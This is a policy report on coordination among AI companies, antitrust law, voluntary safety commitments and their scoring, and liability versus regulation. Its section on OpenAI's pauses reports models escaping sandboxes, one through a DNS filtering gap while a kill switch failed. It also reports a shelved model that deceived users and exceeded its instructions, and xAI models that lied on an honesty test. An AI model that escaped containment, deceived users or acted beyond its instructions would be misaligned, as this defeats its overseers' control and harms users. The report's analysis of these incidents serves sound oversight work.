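In August 2026, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the same game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found large differences between models in the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

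| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models also varied much less than people did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players appeared in all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A model that matches the human average may therefore play very differently from most humans.

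These percentages are weak evidence of how cautious a model is in general. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very averse to them, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the larger models, which may follow the game much better. Presenting the same game through a different story changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points.

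A game with known payoffs can test one step of an argument, and this one casts doubt on the idea that rivals will hold back simply because both would earn more by doing so. Neither experiment measures what a company would do, though. The human players had a few pounds at stake and could not talk to each other, whereas companies have boards, lawyers, regulators and years to negotiate. The setback hit only the winner, so no player's recklessness could destroy a rival or harm the public. Every participant also had a competitor, so the human experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

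### What a private agreement would need

Together, the models and experiments suggest that a private agreement has the best chance if a few companies can see each other's progress and respond quickly to a breach. The 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, met none of these conditions. It asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

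Companies need to see more than their rivals' released products, since the dangerous lead may be in a model that nobody outside the company has used. They also need to agree on what they are looking for. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Felstead describes one answer, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger is below an agreed level.

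In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies punish cheating by racing, which exposes them all to the disaster they wanted to avoid. Once a company has cheated, they would all do better to forgive it and hold back again, but a company that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat. A smaller penalty that fell only on the cheating company would be more credible, but private companies have few ways to impose one.

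An agreement to hold back is harder to monitor when it has more members, but companies left outside it can catch up. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. A pact among American companies would face this problem with Chinese companies even if every member kept to it.

### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, an agreement that met these conditions might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these, since rivals would be promising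 each other not to build or release new models.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. If each company separately hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output. A formal agreement carries the greatest risk. Verification, notification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

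Companies that agree to hold back for safety reasons may still lose an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company that tests this could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

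Companies face less legal risk if they hold back without an agreement. In the *Brooke Group* case (1993), the Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful" for rivals to keep prices high only by watching each other. The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model could hold back in much the same way, each responding to what it sees. But real companies would have to learn about each other's unreleased models somehow, and exchanging that information could itself look like evidence of an agreement.

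There is already a legal dispute over when watching rivals becomes agreeing with them. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through Dario Amodei's public essay of 12 September and the supportive replies that other leaders posted the same day. They say this reduces the value of their subscriptions, but they do not object to companies slowing down individually.

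Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. A shared test for dangerous abilities leaves companies free to compete on what they build and when they release it, so courts would normally weigh its benefits. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competition. If members also agree not to release a model until it passes, the agreement is harder to distinguish from one to slow down, because it restricts when they can release.

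Uncertainty about antitrust law may hinder even cooperation on testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage joint work on unreleased models, the ones companies would most need to see. In December 2024 American regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, the American Action Forum notes. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

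AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call it a ruse. Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Suspicion of the request is reasonable because an agreement to slow research spares its members the cost of competing whether or not it makes anyone safer, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies want safety or less competition.

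Most of the experts that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption. Many preferred official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But federal approval would not stop state attorneys general or customers from suing. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, but unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

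## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

Rivals that promise each other they will slow down could face an antitrust case. A company takes less legal risk if it makes its promise to a government or to the public, and AI companies have made many such promises since 2023. Their record shows how well companies keep voluntary commitments when they have money at stake.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

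On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies would:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming)
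2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated sound and images
6. publish what their models can and cannot do
7. do research on risks to society
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

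These promises covered less than they seemed to. The July promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model about as powerful as GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still keep its promises. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

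The wording was also loose. In the seventh promise, for instance, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

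At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let a British government institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more demanding pledge. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. According to the official page for the commitments, more had joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not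 keep the risk below those thresholds.

That last promise is the strongest in either document, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Companies also promise to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and they can change their approach if they publicly explain why.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The vague wording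 of the promises caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%. The paper reports an average of 44.6% for the eight that signed in September, but the individual scores it lists for them average about 43%.

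Companies did far better on some indicators than on others:

| What the company's publications had to show | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
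| It empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies gain customers by advertising what their models can do, and they all earned the information-sharing point just by belonging to the same government-run consortium. The indicators that few companies met require work that is more expensive or that reveals information about the company to outsiders.

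Of the eight promises, companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, at 92%. Many got full scores because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other promise. Companies scored 34% on the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Of the 16 companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three possible points, two others earned one each, and eleven earned none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, which matches the 17% average in the paper's abstract but not the 22.9% in its main text.

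### When a company keeps a promise in private

A score of zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full without leaving any public evidence. Suppose that a share *k* of companies keep a promise, and that a share *d* of those publish proof. The score then measures

*k* × *d*,

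and nobody outside the companies knows *d*. A score of 17% for protecting weights could mean that 17% of companies protect them and all of those say so, or that half protect them and a third of those say so. Companies have a good reason to stay quiet here, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. For flaw-reporting rewards, secrecy makes little sense because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The 34% is therefore stronger evidence of broken promises than the 17%.

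Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies' own claims do not prove that they kept their promises either. Meta said it had met the information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic set a better example by publishing a web page that lists each of its promises alongside what it has done. The page presents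 only the company's view, but it gives outsiders claims to check.

### What the safety frameworks promise

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

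These grades measure how much a company promises in its framework, and it may do more or less in practice. The standard is demanding for a young field, and it comes from an earlier proposal by one of the same researchers. The 54% is more informative than the low scores because it counts only commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company can carry on without breaking its promise. Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible. If one company releases a dangerous model, the others can lower their standards without breaching their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

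### Anthropic gives up its guarantee

The best-known change came in February 2026, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under the policy's original "if-then" rules, the company had to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, however, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of these thresholds without equivalent measures.

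Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the most capable models would need. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

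According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive gave TIME the simpler reason that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The careful company in Gan's model is in this position.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules also put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. A strict promise creates this pressure because the company faces tighter requirements if its tests find a dangerous ability. A law that relied on companies' own tests would do the same.

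The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks from its models, which outside experts review in some circumstances. Anthropic no longer promises to pause, though it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

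It is debatable whether this broke a promise. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. But the Seoul signatories also promised not to build a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and it is hard to see how a company can honour that while giving up its guarantee to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that walking back a promise hurts a company even if it has a strong reason. It may also weaken later agreements, because restraint can depend on what companies expect of each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and rivals have less reason to expect restraint from a company that has withdrawn an earlier promise.

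Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it covered fewer kinds of insider threat. Either change may have been sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can always amend one it is about to break, and outsiders then have to judge its motives.

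### Disputed releases

Gallagher's article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. The article describes three releases from 2025 and 2026 that the group believes went against the developer's own framework.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it could give hackers substantial help. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards in case the model pursued goals of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It added that it had no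 robust way to test for that ability.

Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguard depends on a test that the company cannot perform reliably. No independent body had the authority to settle the question before the release.

Google's framework requires new safety tests when an update makes a model considerably more capable. In February 2026, the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new tests, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already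 been running on this newer model. If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept its promise but failed to show that it had.

The xAI case is the clearest because the company had committed to a numerical limit. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that can act on its own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. The score alone does not show whether the limit made xAI more careful or the company trained the model to pass the test.

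Gallagher also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's new AI law and left its more detailed promises in a document with no legal force. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and the European Union. This division is understandable, because a company that put all its goals in its legal framework could be fined for missing any of them.

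### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Later in 2026 OpenAI took several precautions that were far more burdensome than publishing a report. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold after the two weeks.

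OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down its AI training. The first was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The second was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A voluntary threshold therefore seems to have played some part in the decision, although a break-in had already shown the danger.

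The company also introduced closer monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must stop the training or test.

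On 20 September another model, used for internal research, escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, states that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

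During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and did more than users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

### Why did OpenAI hold back?

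Self-interest can explain much of this. A model that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens customers, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be especially good at working without human help. This fault would therefore have harmed its paying customers, who are most likely to reward safety in such cases.

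OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it might have, because it still had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before. Its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

There is less evidence that OpenAI acted from fear of regulation. It did not cite a legal duty for the August pause. On 9 September, between the two pauses, it called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. However, a company can ask for rules in order to influence them. OpenAI also signed the September 2026 accord the day after it shelved Astra,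 but with a launch planned for October, it had to decide whether to release the model around then anyway.

OpenAI held back voluntarily, at considerable expense and while its competitors continued. However, both pauses followed escapes, so they show that a company will stop after a serious failure of its own. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused trouble. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight, because the company found the problem in tests before any customer used the model.

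OpenAI's two-week pause in August did not lead its closest rival, Anthropic, to pause too. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic may have been right, and Axios notes that both companies were delaying some releases or offering them to selected partners first. The episode is only a weak test of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that rivals would follow a credible commitment to caution, because a two-week pause is hardly such a commitment.

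### What would companies have done anyway?

Even a complete record of which promises companies kept would not be enough to show how much the promises achieved, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without them. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but they would probably do so anyway to attract customers, so that promise may have changed nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. If neither would have shared it without the promise, that promise may have achieved more than the reporting promise, even though it scored 12.5% and the reporting promise scored 100%.

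Comparing groups of companies does not solve the problem. The July 2023 signatories outscored the September ones by about 24 percentage points, but both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. The researchers also counted anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, so some of the scores may reflect work that began before the first promises in July. Nearly every leading American developer signed, which leaves no good comparison group of similar companies that didn't.

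Changes inside the companies are more informative. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy required it to meet its own standard before releasing more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and some companies have since added similar filters. Anthropic is reporting its own success, and public concern about such weapons might have led it to build the filters anyway. But it set the requirement before it had the models that triggered it, which makes it more plausible that the promise mattered.

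Anthropic's decision to withdraw its guarantee also suggests that the promise could have changed the company's behaviour. Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that the rules for more capable models might soon require something it could not do alone.

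## When does a mandate do worse than voluntary precautions?

A company that chooses its own precautions can still face lawsuits if its model injures people. A mandate is worth having only if it improves on what lawsuits and voluntary promises already achieve, and in several situations it does not.

### Rules before harm or lawsuits after it

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of getting companies to take precautions. Under liability, a company decides how careful to be and pays if harm follows. Under safety regulation, an authority decides in advance how careful the company must be, and can punish it for skipping a precaution even if nobody gets hurt. Which works better depends on whether companies or the authority know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs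 to run.

Liability works better than a mandate when companies know more about their own risks than the regulator does, because each company can fit its precautions to its own case. A regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to give them all the same rule. Suppose a safety test costs 5, and it prevents an expected harm of 12 at a frontier developer but only 2 at a small company with a much weaker model. With one frontier developer and three small companies, requiring the test of everyone costs 20 and prevents an expected harm of 18, so the mandate is worse than no rule. Small companies that expected to pay for all the harm they caused would be right to skip the test, because it costs more than the harm it would prevent.

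AI developers usually know more than regulators about how they trained a model and how it behaved in tests. Governments may know more about some of the dangers, such as what someone trying to make a biological weapon lacks or how foreign spies steal software. The case for relying on liability rather than mandates is therefore stronger for ordinary errors and less clear for catastrophes.

The ability to pay points the other way. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of a disaster by *d*, and that the disaster would do harm *H*. Society gains from the precaution if *c* < *dH*. But a company with assets *A*, smaller than *H*, that has a chance *q* of losing a lawsuit after the disaster will take the precaution only if

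*c* < *dqA*.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion risks doing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% prevents $5 billion of damage on average. It saves the company at most $0.5 billion, so the company declines. If victims have only an even chance of winning their case, the company saves just $0.25 billion, a twentieth of what society would gain.

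A regulator can avoid this problem because it acts before the disaster, while the company still has money to lose. In the example, a $1 billion fine for skipping the precaution would change the company's decision. Some proposals would instead have developers pool their liability, though the worst disasters could cost more than the whole industry owns.

A developer might also avoid liability altogether. Someone who releases a dangerous virus may have consulted several chatbots and a textbook, and the victims would have to show that one particular model's help was decisive. An extreme catastrophe could leave few survivors to sue and no working court to hear their case.

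Liability is usually cheaper to enforce than regulation. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell considers the negligence rule, under which a company pays for harm only if it took too little care. Courts examine a company's conduct only after it has caused harm, whereas a regulator checks companies whether or not they have caused any. If one company in a hundred causes harm, a court has one company to examine and a regulator has a hundred, so the court can examine that company more closely. This saving matters when thousands of businesses use AI for routine work, but it matters much less for frontier developers, because there are so few to inspect.

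Shavell thinks societies are broadly right to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Catastrophic AI harm looks like one of those hazards, because the company responsible could not pay for it and might never be sued. A chatbot's bad advice about cancelling a booking looks like a typical accident, and a detailed mandate against it could easily cost more than it saves.

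*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk by the right amount, since regulators know too little and companies can escape paying for harm. Using both is generally better, because the law can set a minimum for everyone and the threat of lawsuits can push the companies with the largest risks to do more.

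Voluntary promises can strengthen that threat. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that industry best practice often grows out of such promises and can form the basis of a negligence case. A developer that skipped a test all its rivals run would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. But the added legal risk might tempt companies to promise less, and it does nothing about damages they could not pay.

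### A weak rule on the wrong company

Many businesses that sell AI products adapt a general model built by another company, as a medical software company might turn a chatbot into a tool for doctors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating the company that adapts the model can make the product less safe. This can happen even though that company is a reasonable one to regulate, since it knows its customers and has the last chance to fix a problem.

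In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist company can then improve its performance and safety. The finished product earns more if it performs better or is safer. The two companies share the revenue, but each pays for its own improvements. Before either invests, a regulator can announce a minimum level of safety for the developer's system, the finished product, or both.

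In the paper's basic example, a developer and a specialist split revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 1, and a company that adds *x* units pays *x*². Performance works the same way and the rules do not affect it, so this calculation omits it. Each company receives ½ for each extra unit of safety, and its marginal cost is 2*x*. With no rule, each therefore adds 0.25, where the two are equal. The product reaches 0.5, and each company gains 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19.

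Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach 0.4. The market already delivers 0.5, but this minimum makes the product less safe. The specialist must now make up for anything the developer leaves out, so if the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to add the full 0.4. The developer then collects 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.19 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety. The same thing happens with any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5.

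The paper's formulas give these results for four possible rules:

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 for the developer's model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 for the model, 1 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

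Under the strictest rule in the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. They could not have reached this outcome by trusting each other. If the developer had voluntarily raised its own contribution to 0.5, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's gain would have fallen to 0.125. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, since each company can invest more knowing that the law requires the other to do the same.

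A weak requirement on the developer would not be enough. If the law required a safety level of 0.1 for the model and 0.45 for the product, the developer would cut its safety work to 0.1 and the product would reach only 0.45. A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the specialist pays the whole expense and may abandon the product if the minimum is too high.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs have this general shape and an unregulated market would lead both companies to invest in both safety and performance. Letting the companies negotiate how to split the revenue does not prevent the backfire. However, most of the analysis covers one developer and one specialist, with no competitors. It also assumes that the specialist can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards, as they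 note, and a medical software company probably could not remove a model's hidden tendency to deceive. Both problems make a rule aimed only at specialists look even less promising.

### When customers already make up the difference

Tsoy analyzes a similar supply chain but finds no backfiring. The main reason seems to be that the businesses that buy the AI model respond to it differently. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what it receives, unless a rule forces it to make up a shortfall. Tsoy's businesses have a target for the finished product and make up any shortfall without a rule, so a minimum below that target changes nothing.

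Suppose each business wants 10 units of safety and the provider's model comes with 4, so each business adds 6. If the law requires 8 units in the finished product, nothing changes. If it requires 12, the businesses have to do more, and the provider does at least as much as before. A safer model saves the businesses work, and the provider can charge for part of that saving because the two sides negotiate its fee after it has invested. In the economic model where a mandate backfires, the companies agree on how to split revenue before they invest, and the developer gets the same share whoever does the safety work.

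An audit of the provider can fail in a different way, by leaving the product no safer. If it forces the provider to raise its contribution from 4 units to 7, each business cuts its own from 6 to 3, and the total stays at 10. The product becomes safer only if the audit requires more than 10 units from the provider. A moderate requirement can still save money, because the provider does the work once instead of each business repeating it.

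Rules that are too strict can drive the provider out of the market or persuade businesses not to use its model. Larger fines for accidents lead to more safety work but lower profits. Subsidies raise both, at the taxpayer's expense. Dividing the existing liability differently between the provider and its customers has no effect on safety, because the provider adjusts its fee.

Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement. For the everyday products that Tsoy's analysis covers, the risk that a mandate backfires depends on what businesses do. A business that tests its finished product against a target behaves like Tsoy's travel agencies, whereas one that adds the same filters to any AI model is closer to Laufer and colleagues' specialist. A lawmaker who does not know which is more common could start by setting a minimum for the developer's model, which does not reduce safety in either analysis.

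### Promises with penalties

A mandate can also do harm by forbidding risks that are worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this danger in a race between developers. A careless developer moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

A simplified version with two companies shows the problem. Suppose two careful companies each earn 1 a year on average, and careless development is 1.5 times as fast but ends in disaster with probability *p*. Two careless companies then earn 1.5(1 − *p*) each. If only one is careless, it wins the whole prize and earns 3(1 − *p*), while the other earns nothing.

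When *p* is below one third, both companies earn more if both are careless than if both are careful. At 20%, for example, each earns 1.2 instead of 1, so a law requiring them to be careful would reduce each company's earnings by 0.2. When *p* is above 78%, a company is better off being careful even if there is a 50% chance that its rival is careless. Between those levels, the companies have a collective action problem. At 60%, two careful companies earn 1 each and two careless ones earn only 0.6 each, but a company that is careless alone earns 1.2.

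Punishing all careless development would solve the problem when the risk is 60% but do damage when it is 20%, and early in a technology's life a regulator may not know which risk applies. Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to commit to safety, and punishing only those that break that commitment. In the example, companies facing a 20% risk would not sign. Companies facing a 60% risk would gain from signing together, and any penalty above 0.2 would remove the temptation to cheat.

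An agreement to take precautions works only if the penalty for cheating exceeds the gain and whoever imposes it, whether other companies or an institution, can detect violations. Signatories also need some way to respond to a rival that refuses to sign. Otherwise the rival gets a payoff of 1.2 by staying outside and racing against a careful company.

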